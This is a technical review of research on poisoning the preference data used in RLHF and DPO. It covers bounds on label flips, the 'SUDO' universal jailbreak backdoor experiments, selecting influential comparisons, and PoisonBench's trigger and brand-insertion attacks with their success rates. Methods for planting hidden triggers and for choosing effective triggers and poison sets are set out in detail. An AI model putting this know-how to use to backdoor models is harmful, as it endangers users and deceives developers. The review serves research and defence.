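This hardness gives developers little protection, because it concerns the worst cases and an attacker can use a set of flips that is good but not optimal. The paper includes two algorithms that search for small sets of flips, so that researchers can measure how vulnerable a dataset is. In one test on 50 comparisons from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both found a hidden set of seven flips in under a second. After training on the flipped labels, the model's probabilities were about 19 times as far from those of the honestly trained model as from the target.

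But the authors had created that target by flipping seven labels at random, so they knew a seven-flip solution existed. The experiment shows that the search works, but it is not evidence that seven flips could make a model do something harmful. The model also only scored existing pairs of answers, using features from a frozen text encoder, and did not generate text.

For a developer, the more useful results are two tests that can prove an attack impossible. One of them rules out every attack with K flips if

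(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the length of the longest shift, and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. For the earlier numbers, with B = 0.2 and no leftover gradient, the test rules out attacks of up to 249 flips if μ is 1, the same as the simple bound. It rules out up to 278 flips if μ is 0.807, and up to 486 if μ is 0.263. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports μ = 0.807 for 401 randomly chosen comparisons and μ = 0.263 for 401 selected to be unlike one another.

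The difference between those values suggests a problem for large datasets, because a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons brings μ close to 1 and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons almost certainly contains such a pair. The other test avoids this by measuring how closely the shifts align as a group. It rules out K flips if ‖g‖ − ε is greater than √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of all the shifts. That norm is the greatest length a combination of the shifts can have when its coefficients form a vector of length 1.

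Either test can guarantee safety against a given number of flips, but failing both doesn't mean that an attack exists. The developer has to specify the attacker's target first, because g depends on it. A guarantee against one harmful model does not cover a slightly different harmful model closer to the honest result.

### The cheapest way to a given reward model

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, examines whether an attack that already works could have the same effect with fewer flips. It often could, because labels affect a linear reward model only through one sum per feature, so any two sets of labels that produce the same sums train the same model. Suppose that flipping comparison A changes only the first sum, flipping B changes only the second, and flipping C changes both by the same amounts. The attacker can then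 flip C instead of both A and B.

A dataset with many more comparisons than features has many such substitutes. On synthetic data, they reduced the number of labels the attacker had to flip once there were roughly five comparisons per feature. Adding features to a reward model while keeping the old ones can raise the minimum number of flips but cannot lower it, because the attacker then has more sums to match.

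The paper avoids the NP-hard search by allowing fractional flips. It treats each label as the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer, and lets the attacker set it to any value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the total change is then a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently. If ten people label each comparison, a change of 0.3 means that three of them switch sides. If only one person labels each comparison, the attacker has to round each label to 0 or 1, and the result misses the target. In synthetic tests of this one-label case, the miss could be as small as about a tenth of the attack's total effect when the dataset was large enough.

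The paper also proves lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip to reach a given reward model. Someone who controls k labels can reach any reward model for which that minimum is k or less, and this may include models that a naive attacker could reach only with many more flips. Developers who consider only the most obvious way an untrusted annotator could misuse their labels could therefore underestimate the risk.

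### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study injection, where the attacker leaves the honest comparisons unchanged and adds new ones until training produces a chosen target model.

The opening example shows why adding comparisons takes more of them than flipping does. Once the attacker has reversed the preference, the model gives the harmful answer a 70% chance of winning, so each added comparison favoring that answer pulls with a weight of only 0.3. A flip changes the pull by 1, because it also removes an honest label that pulled the other way with a weight of 0.7. Overcoming the total honest pull of 400 therefore takes 400 flips or 400/0.3 ≈ 1,333 added comparisons. Nika and colleagues' attacker can do slightly better by writing pairs of answers whose features differ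 in the most effective way. Their formula for a linear reward model, applied to this example without a penalty, gives about 1,200 added comparisons.

For a linear reward model and single-turn prompts, they prove that the attacker never needs more than

(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖) / 0.278

added comparisons, rounded up, where N is the number of honest comparisons, ω is the target's weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. This grows linearly with the honest dataset. If λ and ‖ω‖ are both 1 and N is 10,000, it comes to about 72,000, seven times as many as the honest comparisons. The figure is so high because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every honest comparison pulls against the target as hard as it can.

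The result gives a number that is always enough, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs that many. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* overstates it as proof that the number an attacker must add grows linearly with the dataset. Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the honest dataset, N. If the target is 10 away from the starting weights and λ is 1, the bound is about 360 − N, so it rules nothing out once the dataset holds about 360 honest comparisons.

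To shift a model's behavior in general, the number of labels an attacker flips probably has to grow linearly with the size of the dataset, but this may not be true for a hidden trigger. If there were no honest data, λ‖ω‖²/0.278 labels would be enough for the attack, and that number depends only on the target and the penalty. An attacker whose trigger has its own feature is in nearly the same situation, however large the dataset is.

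Nika and colleagues also compare the two training methods. They conclude that the farther the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near its starting point relative to RLHF. Their comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it applies only if the honest dataset is small or the target is very distant. They argue that harmful targets are usually distant, which may be true, but with tens of thousands of honest comparisons, the distance would have to be very large for the comparison to apply.

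### What the attacker has to know

All three papers assume a very well-informed attacker.

| Work | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | Existing labels | All comparisons, the features and the training loss | A minimum number of flips |
| *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* | Existing labels, by fractions | All comparisons and labels, the features and the target reward | The cheapest label changes for a given target |
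| Nika and colleagues | Nothing existing, but can add comparisons with any difference in features | Everything, including the starting model and training method | A number of additions that is always enough |

Few of the people who handle preference labels know this much. An annotator sees only their own items. An intruder who copies a vendor's files may have every comparison but lacks the developer's model, and therefore its features. They could use a public model as a substitute, though the smallest set of flips that works against one model may not be enough against another. A dishonest employee of the developer comes closest to the attacker in these papers.

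An annotator also can't choose freely which labels to flip. If the best 250 flips are scattered across 100,000 comparisons, someone who labels 2,000 comparisons will receive only about five of those flips. The rest must come from less effective choices among their own items, so they will need more than 250 flips, and their items may not contain enough useful ones for the attack to work. Because real attackers will usually need more flips than the theoretical minimum, that minimum is a cautious figure for planning defenses.

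### From fixed features to real language models

That caution holds only as long as the log-linear model describes the system fairly well. Several parts of the argument fail for a language model when training updates the whole network. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. But these gradients change as the model learns, so the shift is no longer fixed. The loss may also have many minima, so flips that cancel g at the target make it a point where training could stop but don't guarantee that training will reach it.

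The limit of 2β per flip also no longer holds, because it assumes that feature vectors have a length of at most 1, and a neural network's gradients have no such limit. One comparison could have much more influence than the formula allows, so a developer can't treat 250, or any number calculated this way, as a safe minimum for a real model.

In RLHF, flipping a label shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by a fixed vector, just as in DPO. But the flip's effect on the chatbot's answers also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a theorem about the reward model does not extend to the finished chatbot.

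The theory is least informative about triggers. In a log-linear model, a handful of poisoned comparisons may be enough to plant a backdoor if the features capture the trigger, but no number is enough if they don't. A real network can learn new features as it trains. None of the three papers addresses how many poisoned comparisons a network needs to learn to detect a secret word, and researchers have had to measure this by experiment.

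*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* considers the case where the features also change. In the worst case for the developer, the attacker has to match only one sum instead of one per feature, and may need to flip far fewer labels. The paper calls this too pessimistic for practice, because training would have to reach one particular solution out of many.

The same paper includes the most direct test on real language models. It started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, and used the untrained model's features to calculate a version that flips fewer. It then trained three models with DPO on each set of labels, updating all the weights. The table shows how much longer their answers were than those of a model trained on honest labels.

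| Dataset and model | Fewer flips | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

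On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, the attack with fewer flips worked about as well as the original or better. On HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000, it eliminated more flips but lost part of the original's effect (half for Phi-3.5-mini). The main results don't include a run of the original attack cut to the same number of flips, so it is unclear from the HH-RLHF figures how much the careful choice of labels helped. As predicted, the reduction in flips was greater on the larger dataset, smaller for models with more features, and absent on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

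These results suggest that the fixed-feature theory is a usable approximation for some general shifts in behavior, even when the whole network is learning. However, the more efficient attack flipped only modestly fewer labels, still between about 5,600 and 6,400 on HH-RLHF. Length is also an easy target, because any two answers of unequal length carry information about it and the model needs no new feature to represent it. A secret word that appears in no honest comparison is a much harder test of the theory.

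## Experiments that plant a universal jailbreak trigger through a reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested a secret trigger word in 2023, before any of those three theory papers appeared, and presented the results at ICLR in 2024. They found that 212 false comparisons, 0.5% of the data, were enough to corrupt a reward model, but corrupting the finished chatbot took about ten times as many. Several later experiments build directly on theirs.

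In a smaller experiment earlier that year, *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-2 to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the data for a small reward model, with the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger, and reinforcement learning transferred the backdoor to GPT-2. The attack worked 98% of the time when "cf" was in the prompt, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about one point. But their attacker controls the whole training process and distributes the finished model, which is far more power than an annotator has, and the planted behavior was a single wrong word. Rando and Tramèr wanted a backdoor that works for any harmful request, and they limited their attacker to an annotator's role.

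### A simulated annotator

The attacker adds the word "SUDO" to the end of each harmful prompt and labels the more harmful of the two answers as the less harmful one. The word comes from a command that gives a computer user administrator powers. The chatbot should behave normally on prompts without "SUDO", so that nobody notices the attack.

Hiring annotators to collect new comparisons would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. They added the trigger to the prompt and flipped the label in a random share of these comparisons. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used the same data in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* and count 42,537 comparisons in it.

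They then trained Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They started with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. To make reward models, they added a final layer that outputs a single score to each fine-tuned model and trained it on the harmlessness comparisons alone. They then used PPO to train chatbots of both sizes against the 7B reward models.

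Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned comparisons in the fine-tuning data, so the chatbots were trained on some harmful answers after the word "SUDO" before reinforcement learning began. They say they did this for simplicity, and add in a footnote, without figures, that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean.

### How far the reward model turned

Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer answer higher. Rando and Tramèr measured it on about 2,200 pairs the model had not seen, once with the original prompts and once with the trigger added to every prompt.

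| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons (approx.) | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
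| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 74% is good for this dataset, because the honest labels are so inconsistent. If the trigger reversed every judgment, a model with that accuracy would still be right 26% of the time, so 28.2% is close to a complete reversal. Assuming that right and wrong judgments are equally likely to flip, the trigger reversed about 95% of them at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about two thirds at a rate of 0.5%, where accuracy was 42.5%.

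The network learned most of what the secret word meant from 212 poisoned comparisons in a dataset with about 42,000 honest ones.

The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 10% of the training data poisoned. A developer who tests the model only on ordinary comparisons would therefore see nothing wrong.

One passage of the paper lists the smallest poisoning rate as 0.05%, which is a misprint, since 212 out of 42,537 is 0.5%. The introduction gives the drop in accuracy as 75% to 44%, which matches the average across the two model sizes. Each figure in the table comes from one trained model, so differences of a point or two mean little, including the 13B model's slightly higher accuracy with the trigger at 4% poison than at 3%.

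Accuracy shows which answer scored higher but not by how much, so Rando and Tramèr also compared the score gap on each pair with and without the trigger. In the poisoned models, the pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the safe answer without the trigger tended to have the largest gaps in favor of the harmful answer with it. This pattern grew stronger with the poisoning rate, so the reversals became larger as well as more frequent.

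### What happened to the chatbots

Rando and Tramèr tested the finished chatbots by generating answers to 224 random test prompts, each with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts before a reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, so any difference in scores had to come from the answers themselves.

When the training data contained no poison, adding "SUDO" to a prompt had no effect. In both model sizes, the backdoor first appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. Average scores on ordinary prompts did not get worse as the rate rose, so by this measure the backdoor stayed hidden.

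The published samples show that the chatbots were crude. One prompt asks whether it would be best to run over a person who won't move from in front of the car. With the trigger added, the 13B chatbot trained on 4% poison replied "Sorry, what was that?", and the one trained on 5% agreed that this was the only way. The 7B chatbot trained on 5% poison rambled about driving a big truck and ended by asking what to do. The unpoisoned chatbots of both sizes answered "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and that some models still wrote poor text.

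The low scores are thus good evidence that the trigger made the chatbots approve of harm, but weaker evidence that an attacker would have got useful instructions from them. A more capable chatbot with the same backdoor could be much more dangerous, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

### Why the backdoor was hard to pass on

The 7B reward model trained on 4% poisoned data had an accuracy of 30.4% with the trigger, and the one trained on 5% had 28.2%. Despite these similar accuracies, only the second produced a chatbot with a clear backdoor. Something other than how the reward model ranks answers must therefore matter during reinforcement learning.

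Part of the explanation is that the attacker no longer chooses the answers. The reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chatbot writes one. If the chatbot initially does so on 2% of the prompts that contain the trigger, and writes one answer to each prompt, it will write about four harmful answers per pass through the data with 212 such prompts, and about 43 with 2,127. Meanwhile, training on tens of thousands of ordinary prompts teaches it to give harmless answers, and some of that training probably carries over to prompts with the trigger.

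The score gap also has to be large enough to overcome the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.3 and the chatbot again starts with 2% of its answers harmful. Under the exp(r/β) weighting from which DPO is derived, a reward model that scores harmful answers 0.3 points above safe ones would raise that share to only about 5%. A gap of 1.5 points would raise it to about 75%. As in this invented example, two reward models can rank every pair in the same order, and so have the same accuracy, but produce very different chatbots.

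Rando and Tramèr give a similar account, in which more poison makes the reward model more confident and supplies more prompts on which the chatbot can learn that harmful answers earn a high score. Because both training stages used the same comparisons, raising the poisoning rate changed both things at once, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

This account may also explain why Shi and colleagues saw no such gap. Their model had only two sensible answers to choose from, "positive" and "negative", so it would very often have produced the one the attacker wanted.

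In two variations, the backdoor appeared in the 7B chatbot at a poisoning rate of 3%. The first used two passes of PPO, which gave the chatbot a second chance to happen to generate harmful answers to the same prompts. In the second, Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder. The roughly 1,276 triggered prompts were then all similar, so each harmful answer that earned a high score could make the next one more likely. The resulting backdoor worked well on requests about murder but had limited effect on other harmful topics.

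The reward model for this narrow attack seems to have generalized better than the chatbot. At a 3% poisoning rate, with all the poisoned examples about murder, its accuracy with the trigger was 30.2%, apparently on the same mixed test set as the other reward models. If so, the reward model had learned to favor harmful answers on many topics, but the chatbot had been trained with the trigger on only one.

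### Other variations

The reward model's accuracy fell in much the same way with all six alternative triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried, including a single dollar sign, a string of random characters, five question marks and the phrase "BeHarmfulNow". A developer therefore can't rely on unusual length or strange characters to find a trigger, and five question marks at the end of an angry prompt could easily be innocent.

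Model size also made no clear difference, in either the reward model or the chatbot. But the two sizes tested, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, differ by less than a factor of two, and Rando and Tramèr say that larger models would be needed to confirm this.

They also tested an attacker who poisons only the comparisons where the two answers differ most in harmfulness, as scored by a clean reward model. They describe the effect on the reward model as very close to that of random choice, but the figures are more mixed. With 0.5% poison, this attacker did worse, leaving accuracy at 49.1%, compared with 42.5% for random choice. At 3% it did better, with 29.0% compared with 38.2%. The 38.2% may be an outlier, since the 13B model reached 29.5% with 3% of randomly chosen poison. At 4% and above, the choice of comparisons hardly mattered.

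Adding helpfulness comparisons to the chatbot's harmlessness training made no difference to the backdoor's strength at a poisoning rate of 3%. Rando and Tramèr had suspected that a chatbot trained only to avoid harm might learn to dodge every question, which would limit the backdoor's effect.

In one variation, Rando and Tramèr left out the reward model and trained 7B models by supervised fine-tuning alone, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, the rates at which the full attack succeeded. The trigger did not produce harmful answers on new prompts and topics. They conclude that RLHF makes the backdoor universal, because the same ability to generalize that lets a chatbot learn safe behavior from limited feedback also extends the backdoor to new prompts and topics.

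This conclusion may depend on the data. Fine-tuning trains the model on only the preferred answer, not the rejected one. If a supposedly harmful answer is just vague or rude, imitating it teaches the model little about what the trigger means. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used more explicit examples, in which a harmful answer replaced a clear refusal. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in all, was enough for fine-tuning alone to make the model comply with more than 90% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger. So fine-tuning can plant a fairly general backdoor, although it may not survive later training.

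### What the simulation left out

A real annotator could do more damage than the simulated one by checking that each flipped label favors a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr flipped labels at random, without this check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, which used the same dataset, includes an example of how this can go wrong, in which the prompt asks how to ambush a politician. One answer claimed to have no idea and asked how one could do it, and the other called this a very serious question. The annotator had preferred the first, so flipping the label, if anything, favors the safer answer.

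Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If that rate applies here, about 78 of the 212 flips corrected a label, by the researchers' standards, instead of corrupting it. A dishonest annotator who reads both answers could avoid flipping those labels, and could also write prompts that tend to draw out a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr note that they could not test prompts written for the model under attack.

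The simulation otherwise favored the attacker by assuming that nobody checks for false labels. This was nearly true of the original dataset, because Bai and colleagues spot-checked annotators' writing but did not filter annotators by the quality of their labels. But even a spot check of the writing might catch this attack, since a reviewer who opened a few of the attacker's conversations would find the same odd word at the end of each prompt. *GREAT* similarly objects that rare words are easy to detect and seldom occur in normal use.

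The attacker also needs to control both the prompt and its label. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. A prompt with the secret word would then usually get an honest label, which would work against the backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues did. But Bai and colleagues mixed 137,000 prompts from the comparison data with 369,000 written by a language model. The 2,127 triggered prompts in the successful attack would have made up only about 0.4% of that mixture. The language model saw about ten human prompts at a time before writing new ones, so it might occasionally have copied the trigger, but probably not often enough to make up for the dilution.

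An attacker could try to avoid the need for reuse by choosing a trigger that already occurs in the developer's training prompts. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) finds that common task instructions can serve as triggers for backdoors planted in fine-tuning data. An attacker who poisoned preference labels instead would have to outvote the honest annotators who label prompts containing the same phrase.

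A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model wrote nearly all the answers in the dataset, so during PPO the reward models scored answers from the LLaMA-2 chatbots under attack that differed from those they had trained on. This may have weakened the backdoor, because a reversal learned on one model's answers may not carry over fully to another's. Ordinary preference training can still work despite such a mismatch. Bai and colleagues found that models more than fifty times smaller than the Anthropic model improved when trained against reward models built on its answers.

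A developer who collects new comparisons from each version of the chatbot would remove the mismatch. An annotator who kept the job could then label the current chatbot's answers in each round and regain some of the control lost under PPO. Rando and Tramèr say only that the attack might behave differently in such a process, and they did not test it.

### Whether RLHF is robust

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and say that a poisoning rate of 5% "might be impractical in real scenarios". They suggest that RLHF resists poison because it already copes with annotators who often disagree. That explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because the reward model is the part that learns from the labels, and 0.5% poison was enough to corrupt it. Disagreement could still help indirectly by keeping the gaps between reward scores small, which would weaken the signal PPO trains on,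 but then the protection would shrink as developers collect more consistent labels.

The 5% figure has nevertheless become the standard summary of the attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, repeats it for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The report calls the attack "a particularly potent threat" because it works on any request, and notes that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside the laboratory. The figure comes from one dataset and one training method, with no tests between 4% and 5%, so it is not a safety limit for other systems.

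Later experiments suggest that this robustness does not extend to every kind of preference training. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO also needed about 4% to 5% poisoned data when they chose comparisons at random, but that 0.5% could be enough when they chose the most influential ones. Rando and Tramèr had gained no such advantage against PPO by choosing comparisons carefully. Baumann (2024) applied the same attack to DPO and three related methods in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, and also questioned their robustness. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee protection either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports planting a jailbreak trigger with a small amount of poisoned data in reinforcement learning that uses no reward model.

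Later work suggests, however, that the original combination of a reward model and PPO is more robust. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned 25% of the comparisons in *Competition Report* because they needed five LLaMA-2 models with dependable backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning the reward model alone failed even at 5%, and the attack succeeded only when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr's chatbots had also gone through poisoned fine-tuning, which could have made them more likely to write the first harmful answers for the reward model to reinforce. Their 5% may therefore be too low for an annotator who can corrupt only the preference comparisons.

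## Experiments on direct preference optimization

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, false labels reached the chatbot only through a reward model, which could reinforce only the harmful answers that the chatbot itself wrote. DPO trains the chatbot on the comparison, which already contains a harmful answer, and makes that answer more likely relative to the safe one. In the earlier example, the chatbot starts out answering 2% of triggered prompts harmfully. With 212 poisoned comparisons, PPO has about four harmful answers to reinforce in each pass, while DPO trains on all 212. DPO also has no later stage in which the attacker needs the developer to reuse the poisoned prompts.

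This makes it sound as if DPO should be far easier to poison than PPO. The experiments support that only in part.

### Choosing the most influential comparisons

Pathmanathan and colleagues applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, using the same harmlessness data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They poisoned randomly chosen comparisons in one version and the comparisons they expected to have the most influence in another.

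To choose which comparisons to poison, the researchers first trained a model with DPO on the honest labels. For each comparison, they used this model to calculate the difference inside the DPO loss, which is large when the model has learned to strongly favor the labeled answer. They poisoned the comparisons with the largest differences, where a flipped label most contradicts what the model learned from the honest labels.

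The table shows results after five passes through the data. A reward model trained on clean data scored answers to 200 test prompts with and without the trigger. Each figure is the difference in score, so a higher number means the trigger made the answers more harmful.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% random | 1% selected | 4% random | 4% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
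| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 212 comparisons, selected flips had a clear effect, while random flips had almost none. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the effect of the selected flips as similar to that of 4% to 5% random poison. Their other measure, a GPT-4 rating from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), supports this for Llama 2, whose answers averaged 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. In the table, though, 0.5% selected poison has less effect than 4% random poison for all three models, and less than half as much for Gemma. Selected poison has to reach 1%, about 425 comparisons, to roughly match or exceed 4% random poison, about 1,700. An attacker who selects comparisons carefully therefore seems to need about a quarter as many, and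 perhaps an eighth as many for Llama 2.

The 0.5% result also depends on long training. After two passes, Llama 2's rating was nearly the same with selected poison (2.09) as with random poison (1.99). A smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made the backdoor stronger. Poisoning a selected 0.1% of the comparisons, about 43, had no visible effect on Llama 2 even after five passes.

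It isn't clear why selection helps so much. The highest-scoring comparisons mostly differ between models. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. This suggests that selection doesn't simply pick the clearest cases, which would help the attacker avoid wasting flips on labels that were already wrong. Two more elaborate methods did no better overall than the simple score. One also used the direction of each comparison's gradient, and the other spread the poison over different topics.

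The low overlap between the models' lists would hinder an intruder who had to rank stolen data with a public model instead of the developer's. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the lists but did not test whether one model's list works against another model, so some of the advantage of ranking might still carry over.

The attack was much harder without a trigger. On Mistral, an attacker who chose which labels to flip had to flip 25% of them, more than 10,000 comparisons, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Random flipping at that rate leaves the labels with no information about which answer is safer, so the chosen flips did roughly as much damage as erasing the safety labels. This fits the earlier theory, in which an attacker without a trigger has to outvote the honest annotators.

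### How much easier DPO is to poison than PPO

When the poisoned examples were chosen at random, an attack on DPO needed about as much poison as one on PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also trained models with both methods on data with 10% random poison and got similar results, but that comparison is little help in estimating the minimum, since 10% is well above the amount needed for either method.

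Pathmanathan and colleagues found that choosing which comparisons to poison helped against DPO, whereas it had barely helped Rando and Tramèr against PPO. They suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it, since the comparisons that most affect a reward model need not be the ones that most affect the chatbot trained against it. The version published at the AAAI conference, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the title's question from alignment in general to DPO, which fits the evidence better.

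*GREAT* compares DPO and PPO more directly, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, and concludes that DPO is more susceptible. With 10% poison, its own attack succeeded on 76% of requests with new triggers under DPO and 69% under PPO. But when the trigger was the word "SUDO", the attack succeeded 68% of the time under DPO and 70% under PPO. These differences are too small and inconsistent to suggest that DPO is several times easier to poison in general.

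DPO may have a larger disadvantage when the fine-tuning data is clean. In one later study, described in the previous section, poisoning only the reward model failed with 5% poison. PoisonBench, the largest set of DPO experiments, also leaves the fine-tuning data clean but plants strong backdoors with 3% poison. However, the two studies planted different behaviors, and getting a chatbot to mention Tesla is probably easier than getting it to help with a crime.

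### PoisonBench's two attacks

Fu and colleagues presented PoisonBench at ICML in 2025. It tests 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters against two kinds of attack. Both attacks use the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as their trigger.

One attack makes a model mention a chosen name or topic. Fu and colleagues tested it with Tesla, Trump, Starbucks and immigration. In 3% of the HH-RLHF training data, about 4,800 of 160,800 comparisons, they had GPT-4o-mini make small edits to the preferred answer so that it included the name or topic. For example, a reply about comfortable trousers for boys mentioned what Trump might wear on a casual day. The edited answers were longer, about 67 words instead of 50, but an independent reward model still scored them well above the rejected answers on average, so most of the labels were still correct.

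The other attack makes a model worse in one respect. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. For each quality, Fu and colleagues looked for pairs in which the preferred answer was much better on that quality but the two answers had nearly the same overall rating. They flipped the labels on the best 5% of these, about 3,100 comparisons. A reviewer who judges overall quality would have little reason to object to a flipped label, because the two answers would seem about equally good.

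An annotator who only labels could not carry out either attack as tested, because both add text to the prompt. The first also rewrites answers, which a model wrote in HH-RLHF. The second requires ratings for the whole dataset to find the best pairs. These attacks fit a vendor that supplies prompts and answers, or an intruder who can edit the finished file.

PoisonBench scores an attack on its success and its stealth. For the first attack, where f is the share of answers that mention the name,

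attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model)

stealth = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|

The poisoned Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in 485 of 8,552 triggered answers (5.67%), and the clean model did so in 5 (0.06%). Attack success is the difference between these rates, 5.61 percentage points. For the second attack, it is instead the drop in a reward model's average score for the chosen quality.

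Stealth was above 97% for nearly all models, but it measures only how often the name is absent from answers without the trigger. Llama-2-13b failed on this measure for Starbucks, with a score of 84%. It mentioned Starbucks in 25% of triggered answers and about 16% of ordinary ones, and a developer would probably notice the mentions in ordinary answers.

The score also doesn't measure how much the attack degrades the triggered answers. In a sample of 100 prompts, answers from the clean Qwen-1.5-14b beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time. After the Trump attack, the model's answers to prompts with the trigger did so 26% of the time. The score doesn't account for the tone of a mention either. When the small model Phi-2 mentioned Trump, the tone was negative 32% of the time and positive 23% of the time.

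### Why success varied so much

Attack success, averaged over the four names, ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Fu and colleagues suggest that this range reflects differences in the models' original training data, design and training methods. Success also varied widely between names for the same model. It was 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla on Llama-2-7b, and 78 for Starbucks and 2 for Trump on Qwen-2.5-7b. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

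The choice of trigger had an even larger effect. The table shows attack success for Tesla with eight triggers, all at a poisoning rate of 3%.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "....." | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
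| ":)" | 5.1 | 48.3 |

Llama-3-8b looks fairly resistant to the Tesla attack with the standard trigger, but it mentions Tesla in almost every triggered answer when the trigger is "SUDO". A low score in PoisonBench is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

Fu and colleagues observe that triggers unrelated to the surrounding text tend to work best. The earlier theory suggests this is because many honest prompts contain "please", and their labels train the model to behave normally, while few honest prompts, if any, contain "energy saving mode". This doesn't explain why a row of dots worked much better on one model and a smiley on the other.

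Yi-1.5-9b may also be less robust than it looks. Even when trained for up to five passes instead of one, it still mentioned Tesla or Trump in fewer than 10% of triggered answers. But in the other attack it was as vulnerable as most models, with an average drop of 27 points.

Bigger models were not consistently safer. The next table gives average attack success for the smallest and largest model in each of six families.

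| Family | Sizes | Inserting names | Lowering quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B, 13B | 66.9, 12.0 | 20.2, 24.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B, 14B | 36.8, 81.9 | 24.5, 28.7 |
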